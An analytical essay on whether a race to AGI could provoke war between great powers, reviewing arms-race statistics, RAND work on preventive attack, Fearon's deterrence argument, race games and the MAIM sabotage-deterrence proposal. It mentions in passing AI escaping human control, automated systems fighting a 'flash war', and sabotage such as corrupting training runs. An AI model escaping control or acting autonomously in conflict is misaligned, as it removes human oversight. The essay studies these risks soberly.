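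AI also spreads as software. A company can copy a trained model to another continent in hours, whereas enriching uranium takes months and requires machines that bombs can destroy. Bombing a data centre would remove computing power and slow the training of the next model, but the existing one would survive. This should make a preventive attack less attractive, as should the prospect that a rival's lead will soon disappear. But governments attacked Iran's nuclear programme despite good reasons to doubt that bombing would work, so these considerations may not prevent an attack.

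AI's civilian value also makes a bargain harder. A country can do without nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, but a country that limited its most capable AI would give up gains in medicine, industry and research. The dispute with Iran centred on a smaller version of this problem. Iran insisted on enriching uranium for its reactors, while the United States offered free fuel and treated Iran's refusal as a sign of bad faith. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states and companies stop trying to limit AI itself and instead agree on ways to distinguish military systems from civilian ones, such as watermarks or separate hardware. That might work for a drone's control system, but it would do little about a general model that can plan deliveries for either a factory or an army.

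The most likely rivals over AI, the United States and China, already have nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects them to remain vulnerable to each other's weapons even with AGI. Judging by the record since 1945, this vulnerability is a strong reason to expect that neither will bomb the other's data centres. It protects them less well against sabotage or cyberattacks, which a government might order because it doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war over damaged computers.

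## What the statistics say about arms races and war since 1816

Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how often arms races end in war by counting every case they can find, including the races that ended without war. They mostly use data from the Correlates of War project, which records wars and lesser uses of force since 1816.

Studies usually start with militarised disputes, meaning confrontations in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers identify the disputes that followed a rapid military build-up on both sides, then compare the share of them that became wars with the share of other disputes that did. If arms races made no difference, the two shares should be roughly equal.

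### From 82% to about 25%

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, applied this design to serious disputes between great powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's arms spending, used it to estimate how fast spending was rising before the dispute, and multiplied the two powers' rates. He classified a high product as an arms race. Wallace found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed a race became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 others.

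The first figure was too high, mainly because of the world wars. Wallace treated a war between coalitions as separate wars between pairs of states. When Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Britain, France and Russia in 1914, that made six possible pairs, so one event could support the theory six times. He even counted the Soviet attack on Japan in August 1945 as a separate case, although the world war was almost over.

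Wallace's index can also count a one-sided build-up as an arms race, because it multiplies the two powers' rates of spending growth. If one power's spending rises by 40% and the other's by 3%, the product is 120, almost the same as the 121 produced when both rise by 11%. Wallace never released the index, and other researchers could not reproduce it.

Diehl (1983) counted great-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 again in *Arms Races and Escalation*, a reply to Wallace's paper of the same main title, and found no reliable difference between the two groups. Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* by testing different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. The table gives her result for all disputes between major states, using Diehl's measure. It also includes newer data on disputes between strategic rivals of every size, for which the measure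 of build-ups is still provisional.

| Count | Year | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

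A chi-squared test shows whether a gap like Sample's could easily be chance. Of her 257 disputes, 31 became wars. If races made no difference, the 53 disputes that followed one should have produced 53 × 31/257 = 6.39 wars, but they produced 14. For each of the four groups (war or no war, with or without a race), the test squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results:

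(14 − 6.39)²/6.39 + (17 − 24.61)²/24.61 + (39 − 46.61)²/46.61 + (187 − 179.39)²/179.39 ≈ 13.0

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, and a value of 13 or more about three times in ten thousand. The test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats every dispute as independent, when the same few rivals appear repeatedly, but the gap is still large enough to take seriously.

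Diehl had only 13 arms races, three of which were followed by war. His figures give a value of only 1.06, which chance would exceed about 30% of the time, so critics of Wallace could reasonably say that the link had disappeared. But three wars is also about what we would expect from 13 races if the true rate were Sample's 26%. Diehl's count is therefore strong evidence against Wallace's 82% but not against Sample's figure.

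Sample also found a positive link whichever measure or list of disputes she used, and dropping the controversial pairs from the world wars changed little. Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had classed as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war within five years. This is weaker evidence against arms races than it seems, because any two hostile states are more likely to fight within five years than in one particular dispute. *Arms races and the international system*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Rochester, used another measure of racing and reports a moderate link and only a slight rise in the likelihood of war.

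Most wars did not follow an arms race, and most disputes that did were settled or faded without war. Suppose that races caused the whole difference in escalation rates in Sample's data, which is a generous assumption. Without races, the 53 disputes that followed one would still have produced four or five wars, so races would account for nine or ten of her 31 wars. The same calculation for the newer data gives about 12 wars out of 200. That share is smaller mainly because few disputes in the newer data followed a mutual build-up.

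### The rivalry behind the race

Spencer-Churchill's objection, that a quarrel can cause both the race and the war, applies to these counts too. A table with only two columns can't show whether the link between races and wars is direct, indirect or spurious. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find this out.

Arms races can appear to make war more likely even if they have no effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20% of disputes between old enemies become wars and 5% of disputes between other states do, whether or not an arms race came first. Old enemies have 200 disputes, 80 of them after a race. Other states have 400 disputes, 20 of them after a race. In total, 17 of the 100 disputes after a race become wars, about twice the rate for disputes without one (43 of 500, or 8.6%).

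Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) studied this problem in *Just Part of the Game?*, using data from 1816 to 2000. They found that arms races occur mostly within enduring rivalries, which are long hostile relationships with repeated armed disputes. An arms race raised the chance of war only in the later phases of these rivalries.

The newer data in the table compare rivals with other rivals. Disputes after a mutual build-up were still 2.6 times as likely to become wars as other disputes. Rivalry in general therefore can't explain the whole gap, though the intensity of a particular rivalry might. These data also count pairs of states, so a war between coalitions still appears more than once.

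It is less clear why an arms race should matter only late in a rivalry. Perhaps arms are more frightening when they belong to a state that has already used force several times. Governments may also arm in the last years before a war because they have already decided to fight, in which case the race is a result of that decision. The correlation fits both explanations, and the evidence on Germany before 1914 partly supports each.

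How the finding applies to the United States and China depends on when their rivalry began. Their armies fought in Korea, and they had crises over Taiwan in the 1950s and again in 1995-96, so their rivalry may already be in a late phase. But they also cooperated for long periods after 1972, and an analyst who dates the present rivalry from the 2010s would call it young.

### Can military spending keep the peace?

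*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers 161 countries over 75 years and concludes that higher military spending slightly reduces conflict in the long run. This seems to contradict the counts of arms races.

For each country and year, they record whether the country was involved in an armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths, and relate this to its military spending in that year and earlier years. They compare each country with itself at other times, which removes the effect of fixed features such as a hostile neighbour. They also remove the effect of changes that affected all countries in a given year, and account for whether the country was already in conflict the year before.

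In the first few years after a rise in military spending, they find no reliable change in the chance of being in conflict. Over 15 to 20 years, a 12% increase in spending, about the typical yearly change, is associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in that chance. This is a small effect, since the average chance is 26%. The effect is stronger in democracies, while in autocracies the same increase is associated with a slight rise in conflict.

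The entire fall comes from conflicts between governments and rebels or other armed groups. Benmelech and Monteiro find no discernible effect on conflict between states, which was under way in only 3% of their observations. A government that buys more helicopters may well deter an uprising, but that is weak evidence of how another great power would respond.

They also look at pairs of countries, using the two countries' combined military spending. They again find no significant effect on direct conflict between the two, of which they have only 40 cases. When they add indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, an 11% rise in combined spending is associated with a 5.4% lower chance of conflict ten years later. They summarise this as evidence that military spending reduces conflict between states, but the result for direct conflict does not support so broad a claim.

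Benmelech and Monteiro say that their long-run estimates are not causal, but they expect the bias to make military spending look more dangerous than it is, because governments that foresee a war spend more beforehand. Over long periods, the bias could also make spending look safer than it is. Countries spend heavily during wars, and most wars are over fifteen years later, so high spending would precede peace even if it did nothing to cause it. Controlling for conflict in the previous year removes only part of this problem.

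The two lines of research can both be right, since they measure different things. A country can spend heavily on arms without being in an arms race. Combined spending is also a poor measure of a race. If two rivals each spend 50 and one raises its budget to 61, the total rises by 11%, the same as if both had raised their budgets to 55.5.

Arms may make disputes rarer but more dangerous. The counts of arms races start with disputes that happened, so they omit any that a strong army prevented. Suppose that two lightly armed rivals would have ten disputes in a century, each with a 10% chance of war, and that heavy arms would cut this to four disputes with a 25% chance each. Either way, they would fight one war on average. A researcher who looked only at disputes would find that arms more than doubled the risk of a dispute leading to war, while one who counted wars per year would find no effect.

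The results also depend on the period studied. Benmelech and Monteiro's data begin in 1948, after both world wars and nearly all the classic arms races. When they estimate the immediate effect using only data up to some year before 1998, higher spending goes with more conflict. The estimate shrinks from the 1970s onwards and is indistinguishable from zero once they include the later years. They suggest this is partly because civil wars had replaced wars between states as the usual kind of conflict. If so, the reassuring average applies better to a world of civil wars than to rivalry between great powers.

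### Does war follow when attack is easier?

Researchers have also tested the theory that war is more likely when technology makes attacking easier than defending. Their results conflict.

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, judged the balance between attack and defence by how wars went. He inferred that defence was strong when evenly matched armies fought for years without a decision, and that attack was strong when one side won quickly in a few battles. Between 1648 and 1789, when fortress-building was at its height and campaigns often turned into a string of sieges, the median war involving a great power lasted four years. Between 1815 and 1913 it lasted less than ten months.

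Wars between great powers fell from 20 in the earlier period to 4 in the later one, or from 0.14 a year to 0.04, although the theory predicts an increase. In wars involving a great power, average battle deaths among the great powers fell from 152,000 to about 39,000. Fearon's explanation, which also appears in the formal models, is that a decisive war is a gamble in which a ruler can lose everything.

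Much besides weapons changed between the two periods, so comparing them can count against the theory but hardly refute it. Fearon also found evidence for the theory. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. Distance usually helps the defender, which could explain this pattern, but neighbours also have more to quarrel about.

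Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, reached the opposite conclusion for great powers and nuclear states between 1800 and 1997. She classed technology as favouring offence, defence or deterrence, and found that this classification significantly predicted both attack and conquest. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly reports that her results hold reasonably well for great powers but not for lesser states. The deterrence category may partly explain her results, since it allows peace among nuclear powers to count as support for the theory.

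*Offense-defense theory* (2005), by Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney, modelled the number of wars and militarised disputes in the international system over time. The results cast doubt on the theory, and other explanations of conflict did better. But a single offense-defense balance for the whole world is a crude measure, because the same artillery may favour the attacker on a plain and the defender in the mountains.

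Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, traces much of the dispute over the theory to competing definitions. For example, Van Evera counted diplomacy as part of the offense-defense balance and found that war since 1815 fit the theory closely. Fearon objects that nearly all of this result depends on whether Britain or Bismarck was resisting aggressors at the time. If so, the finding is close to a claim that war is rare when states act to prevent it.

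Tanks are hard to classify even without considering diplomacy. Many scholars say they favoured attack in the 1930s, yet analysts of the Cold War thought defenders had the advantage in a tank war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Fearon suggests that Germany succeeded early because it used tanks better, which is an advantage for one country and little evidence that tanks favour attack in general. Analysts of AI could easily make the same mistake if one army learned to use it first. Even if they established that AI favours attackers, these tests would give them only weak grounds for predicting more wars.

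### How often great powers fight

Any estimate of how much AI changes the risk of war needs a baseline. Fearon takes his from the political scientist Jack Levy, who catalogued wars with a great power on each side. The table uses the rates for three periods to estimate what to expect over the 73 years since the Korean War ended in 1953. If wars start at random at a constant yearly rate r, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt).

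| Baseline | Great-power wars | Wars per year | Expected in 73 years | Chance of none in 73 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648-1789 | 20 | 0.14 | 10 | Below 0.01% |
| 1815-1995 | 10 | 0.055 | 4 | 2% |
| 1815-1913 | 4 | 0.04 | 3 | 5% |

The present peace would be almost impossible by chance if great-power wars were as frequent as in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and unusual but not astonishing if they were as frequent as in the nineteenth. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined, made a similar calculation in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He put the chance of 65 years with only one great-power war at one in a thousand, using 1495 to 1945 as his baseline.

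Sceptics object to testing a period that someone chose because it was peaceful. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, compares this to the Texan sharpshooter who fires at a barn and paints the target round the holes. Citing work by Cirillo and Taleb, it argues that wars are so irregular that a few decades of peace have no statistical significance. The historian Henry Thomas Buckle made the mistake of reading a trend into such a period in the 1850s, when he wrote that war was becoming rarer and cited nearly forty years of peace that had just ended with the Crimean War.

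Aaron Clauset tested the sceptical view by simulation in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He generated many artificial histories in which the process that produces wars never changes, drawing the size of each war at random from the real record. Lulls like the one after 1940, when large wars between states came only about once every 12.8 years, were common enough in these histories that the real one could be chance. In a related 2018 paper, he estimated that the lull would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

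The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). Ohio State University's Mershon Center reported that he found any apparent decline in how deadly wars are to be within the normal range of variation. The rate at which states start conflicts has not fallen steadily either. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half.

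Pinker and his critics are partly answering different questions. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) notes that studies of interstate wars and of extremely large wars find no decline, while other work finds a downward trend. Few of these tests focus on great powers. War between the strongest states could have declined after 1945 even if the many new states had more small clashes with each other.

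The best evidence that great-power war has really become less common is how early the decline began. Fearon points out that wars between great powers have become rarer since 1495, and most of the drop in the table happened before 1914. The recent peace is more credible as part of this long decline than as a sudden break. Nuclear weapons can't have started the decline, so it is harder to say how much they have added to it.

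The great-power wars that did happen became much deadlier. The five that Levy lists for the twentieth century killed an average of 4.3 million people in battle. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) offers a partial explanation from data on fighting between 1946 and 2008. Civil wars tend to calm down once they become very large, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. A technology that slightly raised the chance of a great-power war could therefore add a lot to the expected number of deaths.

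### What these numbers miss about AI

Studies of arms races mostly measure military spending, and some measure troop numbers, but AI would barely show up in either. Scharre estimates that about 1% of the US defence budget goes to AI. If the United States doubled that amount in a year and changed nothing else, its defence budget would grow by about 1%, and no index of spending would register an arms race. Troop numbers could be misleading, since an army that replaced soldiers with autonomous drones would appear to be disarming. Crescenzi and Diehl called for less reliance on spending data in 1998, before AI made the problem worse.

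Great-power wars are also too rare for this kind of study to detect a modest effect. Suppose again that a technology raises the yearly risk of war between two rivals from 1% to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, a researcher would need about 7,700 observations with the technology and as many without it, and each pair of rivals supplies one a year. Researchers can enlarge the sample by adding smaller states, as the newer data on rivals do, but then they must assume that great powers behave like other states.

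Nearly all the great-power wars in the record also began before nuclear weapons existed. The only later one on Levy's list is the Korean War, when China had no nuclear weapons. Sample's 26% therefore mostly describes states that could lose a war without having their largest cities destroyed. These data can't show how an arms race affects two countries that can destroy each other, because no such pair of great powers has yet gone to war.

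## Whether a state would attack over a lead in AI: the strategic analyses

Analysts who ask whether AI could lead to war between nuclear-armed great powers have to reason from theory and from what governments appear to believe. Most worry about preventive attack. If the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate the rest, a rival that expected to come second might attack before it was too late. Some also consider superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because AGI might quickly design better versions of itself. They use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let one state get its way on everything indefinitely.

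In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists what believers in such a lead expect it to bring: weapons that other states cannot resist, a defence against large nuclear strikes, explosive economic growth, and propaganda that could reshape a rival's politics. A frightened rival could fire missiles at data centres, launch cyberattacks, sabotage power supplies or assassinate researchers. Many of these acts fall short of war, so an attack on an AI project need not start a great-power war, though the other side's response might.

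### What would tempt a government to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, analysed three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI. They found the probability of war low in absolute terms, but considered a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than a war to prevent such a monopoly.

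Their analysis uses four variables: how a government expects power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands. Most of this matches the formal model of preventive war, but that model assumes an attack always stops the rival. In one example, attacking was worth 4.0 to the declining state and waiting was worth at most 3.7. If one attack in four failed to stop the rival and left the attacker with 2.0, attacking would be worth 3.5 on average, and the state would do better to wait. An attack on an AI project could easily fail more often than that, since copies of a trained model may survive elsewhere.

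A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. It rates an attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops AGI first (passage quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*).

The four variables suggest why an existing monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than the prospect of one. A government that wanted to prevent a monopoly would have to attack the country in the lead before anyone knew whether AGI would work or what it could do. A government that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose, and might have new and easier ways to stop a rival, such as better cyberattacks. But in the closest precedent, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four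 years and let it end without attacking the Soviet Union.

Mueller, Burdette, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak reached a similar overall judgement in a July 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on six ways AI could cause the next big war, "and why it probably won't". In his own paper, Mueller argues that the AI race would lead to war only if it gave leaders a new motive for using force, such as insecurity or a belief that they were invincible, and deterrence also failed. He thinks discussions of AI and war often concentrate on the motive and neglect deterrence.

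He also doubts that China would necessarily have a motive to attack. Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work, and rely on China being better at putting it to use. Attacking American laboratories would then defeat the purpose, and China would want to spy on them instead. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure to strike especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear.

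Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes from the RAND paper that if leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, experts who explain its potential to them may be adding to the danger. Keeping leaders uninformed would also be risky, because a government that learned late what a rival was about to achieve would have little time to consider alternatives to force.

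### A lead of months

All of this depends on one state getting a large and lasting lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it possible that the United States will get powerful AI well before anyone else, because it has several advantages in developing it and because a small lead could compound. A company with slightly better AI could use it to do better research, which would produce still better AI. Evidence from late 2026 supports part of this argument.

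METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. A compounding lead requires AI to speed up AI research in this way, so the estimate makes a large lead more plausible. But it does not show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, who can also use AI in their research.

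Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) suggests the opposite. Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with weights anyone can download, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, which matters more for military purposes than an average over many subjects. This suggests that the American lead, though still a matter of months, is larger where it would be most useful in a conflict.

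These comparisons probably understate the lead, because the top American companies have stronger models that they have not released. The gap in ability can also grow while the delay in months stays the same, because AI now improves faster than it used to. If the leader improves by one unit a month, a rival three months behind trails by three units. If both double their pace and the delay stays at three months, the rival will trail by six.

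Theft could shorten the lead further. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reports that the leading companies are far from able to stop a sophisticated foreign intelligence service from stealing their models. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, held back mainly by a shortage of computing power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise predicts that China will follow American projects closely and that American security will be too weak to prevent it. It adds that influential people in China seem less convinced than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, Chinese leaders might not be alarmed even if their intelligence services reported the technical facts accurately.

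On this evidence, a lead in AI models would be decisive only if whoever held it could turn it into overwhelming power within a few months, or if progress became so fast that a few months were enough. Turning a lead into power that quickly looks very hard. James Fearon, writing in the same collection, points out that even with a brilliant design, building a drone swarm takes factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions, and that an army then has to learn to use it. A software weapon would avoid most of these delays, so cyberattack is the most likely way for a short lead to matter.

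### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon argues that even a long lead in AI would not allow one nuclear power to conquer another. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A conflict between states with secure nuclear forces is more like an auction in which they bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the side with the better army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its warheads make it very dangerous to invade. AGI could make the United States or China vastly richer without reducing the danger of invading a nuclear-armed state.

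To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. For example, if 5,000 steps all had to work and each had a 99.99% chance of working, the operation would have about a 61% chance of success. AGI might improve each step, but Fearon doubts that it could reliably estimate the overall chance for a president, since there would be no trial to learn from.

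The other side could also make the task harder by building decoys, randomising its missiles' routes and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became very good, it could deliver bombs in other ways. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Ballistic-missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy ships, and a desperate government could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities.

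Fearon admits that he has no answer to the scenario of an AI that can brainwash generals. But he objects to crediting AGI with any power its promoters can imagine, which he compares to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He reasons that if AI could do anything, nobody should race to build it, because no government could safely be trusted with it. He suggests starting with what even a superintelligence could not do, such as break the laws of physics, predict the toss of a coin it cannot observe, or forecast whether two countries will be at war in a given year.

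He concludes that neither an all-out race nor an attack on a rival's laboratories makes sense. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. In conventional war he expects AGI to help defenders more than attackers, because an advancing army has to expose itself to better-aimed fire. Better cyberattacks might discourage war a little by making generals doubt that their own systems would work.

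Some of Fearon's remedies, such as missiles that accept no orders after launch and bombs hidden in foreign cities, would preserve a state's ability to retaliate but raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war. He grants that trying to restore a weakened deterrent could itself be dangerous. His argument is therefore better evidence that AGI would not make conquest safe than that AGI would leave the risk of war unchanged.

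#### The reply to Fearon

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that even an unjustified worry about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also think that speculating about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be as futile as gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and that a threat may be probable even if it is hard to imagine.

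They make this last point while discussing AI escaping human control, and suggest that Fearon uses the difficulty of defining superintelligence to discount the threat. But Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems with their own aims; what he doubts is whether one state could use AI to dominate another. The comparison with gorillas is a good reason for humility about that question, but it doesn't suggest that a disarming strike is likely.

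The reply about mistaken fear is stronger, and Fearon partly accepts it. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but sees a more serious danger in a crisis where each side fears the other will strike first. German leaders in 1914 likewise acted on fears of Russia's growth that may have been exaggerated. But a state that wanted to stop a rival from reaching AGI would have to attack while the rival's nuclear weapons still worked, and its leaders could see that risk without knowing what superintelligence could do. Mistaken fear would lead to an attack only if it outweighed their well-founded fear of retaliation.

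Rendall and colleagues themselves give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might do the same if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. The comparison is useful, but Kennedy could show the world photographs of the missiles and demand their removal. A government that objected to a rival's research might struggle to say what would satisfy it.

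### Whether speed makes the race safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the period before AGI, while it is unclear what AI can do, is the most dangerous part of the race, because governments unsure of a rival's progress may assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks moving through this period quickly would be safer than prolonging it, provided rivals could roughly see each other's progress.

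She also expects AGI to help keep the peace. It could predict how a blockade would affect a rival's economy, or how a rival might interpret a military exercise. Governments could run their own systems but agree on common methods and formats, so their forecasts of a crisis would be easier to compare. She thinks even partial agreement about the likely results of a move could give diplomats a starting point.

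Brundage draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects competition to make companies and governments neglect safety, and sees signs that it already does. AI companies once held back new models for months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks. Among the crises he fears is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so fast that people cannot stop the fighting in time. Another is an attack to prevent a rival from getting a capability that would, for instance, cancel out the attacker's nuclear weapons. He calls this attack pre-emptive, though the usual term is preventive. The Cold War powers had years to work out the rules of deterrence, and Brundage doubts that governments would have as long with AI.

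Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect advanced AI to arrive at different times. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Many years of uncertainty would be a good reason to want it resolved sooner. If AGI is only a year or two away, speeding up would shorten the uncertainty very little and leave less time for safety work and diplomacy.

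Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which competition discourages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Bargaining models also predict that states will misrepresent their strength to get better terms, which would give them reason to feed false information into any shared forecast. Without openness, faster progress would reduce uncertainty only for the country making it.

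Brundage's flash war also has a weakness. Mueller sets accidental wars aside because he says there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Leaders have nearly always had time to stop and think, even after people have died. That record is reassuring only as long as armies leave leaders that time, and it is little help in predicting how automated forces would behave, since they have never faced each other in a great-power crisis.

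### The race as a game

Governments may race even if they would all prefer not to. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to speed up by neglecting safety. Exactly one country gets there first and receives a payoff for winning, while the other receives a payoff from adopting the technology later.

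A simplified version with invented figures shows how such a game works. Being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that rushes against a careful rival has a 75% chance. If the AGI comes from a rushed programme, each country loses C to accidents and misuse. The table shows one country's average payoff.

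| This country | Its rival | Payoff if C = 2 | Payoff if C = 4 | Payoff if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rushes | Careful | 6.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Careful | Rushes | 2.5 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 4 | 2 | −4 |

If C is 2, a country does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither country could rely on the other's promise to be careful unless someone could enforce it.

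If C is 4, a country does better by rushing only if its rival also rushes. Two careful countries have no reason to change, so cooperation can last without enforcement, but only if each trusts the other to be careful. If C is 10, being careful is better whatever the rival does. With these figures, cooperation becomes possible once C exceeds about 2.7 and no longer depends on trust once C exceeds 8.

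Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result in their fuller model. Countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the risks they perceive. When the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds dangers that accumulate during the race, such as misuse and the spread of AI to more actors, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

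Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like the case in which C is 4. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman point out that these assumptions, which make winning attractive, also imply that a race would raise the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

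In a trust dilemma, a false belief that the other side is racing can start a race. If China puts C at 4 but thinks the United States puts it at 2, China would expect the Americans to rush and would then do better to rush too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China plainly competes in AI, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows, but a country can build good models to sell without aiming at superintelligence or world domination.

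Neither country in these games can attack the other. Adding that option shows when a race might lead to war. Suppose that C is 4 and that attacking a rival who rushes is worth 1.5. This is better than staying careful, which is worth 1, but worse than joining the race, which is worth 2. An attack is the best choice only for a country that cannot speed up, perhaps because it lacks chips or electricity. Policies that keep a rival from catching up may therefore reduce its chance of winning the race but also give it more reason to attack.

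### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of AI, propose using the threat of attack to restrain the AI race. They describe a stand-off they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would not try to get superintelligence for itself, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that without such restraint, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind an enemy.

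The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the losses would be unequal. In a nuclear war both sides would lose their cities, but if two countries wrecked each other's AI projects, the leader would lose more than the follower. Mueller, citing a RAND commentary that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, says that a state losing the race might happily accept a loss of its own to inflict a larger one on its opponent. The threat of retaliation in kind would not deter it. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the follower might not believe it.

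Secrecy makes deterrence harder still. A government could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might hope to corrupt a training run or bribe an engineer undetected, and a threat to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Because sabotage can be hidden, a government might blame an ordinary technical failure on a foreign enemy. MAIM also requires states to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Such a bid is harder to recognise than a missile launch, because a company training a model for its customers may look much like a state trying to build superintelligence.

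It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants, inspectors could no longer account for its enriched uranium, and attacks on AI projects could likewise lead countries to hide them. Countries can also make their projects harder to destroy. The RAND paper on preventive attack recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no single strike could stop development. This would discourage attacks, but it would also weaken MAIM, which works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable. To prevent war, a government has to choose between protecting its projects and leaving them vulnerable, at least for its own data centres.

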